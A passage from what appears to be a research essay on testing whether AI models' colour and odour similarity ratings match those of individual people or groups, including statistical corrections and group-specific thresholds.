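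A large enough group of people will contain a fairly good match for almost anything. Suppose a machine's correlations with people average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. We would expect its best match to be about 0.65 among ten people and about 0.82 among 1,000. Some of that improvement would be luck. Researchers could correct for this by using one set of colors to find the nearest person and another to test the match. They would also have to compare the result with that person's closest human match in a group of the same size.

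Comparing a machine with individual people requires a lot of data from each person. Kawakita and colleagues' participants each rated too few pairs of colors, but Lee, Mayhew and colleagues collected two ratings of every odor from each panelist. Researchers could use those ratings to check whether the network's descriptions match some panelist's as closely as another panelist's do. A panel of fifteen is too small to represent people in general, but we would still learn more about shared experience from this check than from a comparison with the panel's average.

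A compromise is to set a separate threshold for each group. Color-blind people would have to match other color-blind people, who correlate with one another at 0.91, and people with ordinary color vision would have to match others like them, who correlate at 0.88. Both groups pass, but the LAB formula (0.71) and GPT-4 (0.77) fail against people with ordinary color vision. GPT-4 would still pass if the threshold used matching rates, so this rule also requires choosing a measure. Separate thresholds allow a more precise claim, such as that a machine's color experience, if it has any, is like that of people with ordinary color vision.

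Researchers have to define the groups by something other than the similarity ratings, such as genes or a standard test of color vision. Otherwise, they could gather the few people who happen to resemble the machine and call them a group. They should also consider how the machine was trained. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that training language models on people's sensory ratings makes the models' ratings more accurate, so developers could probably train a machine to resemble whichever group they chose.

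Separate thresholds for each group of people seem to be the best rule for color, where a few differences in the eye explain much of what sets color-blind people apart. They work less well for smell. If 20 of the nose's roughly 400 types of receptor came in two versions that varied independently, there would be more than a million possible groups. Most groups in a study would contain one person at most, so there would be no differences within the group from which to calculate a threshold.
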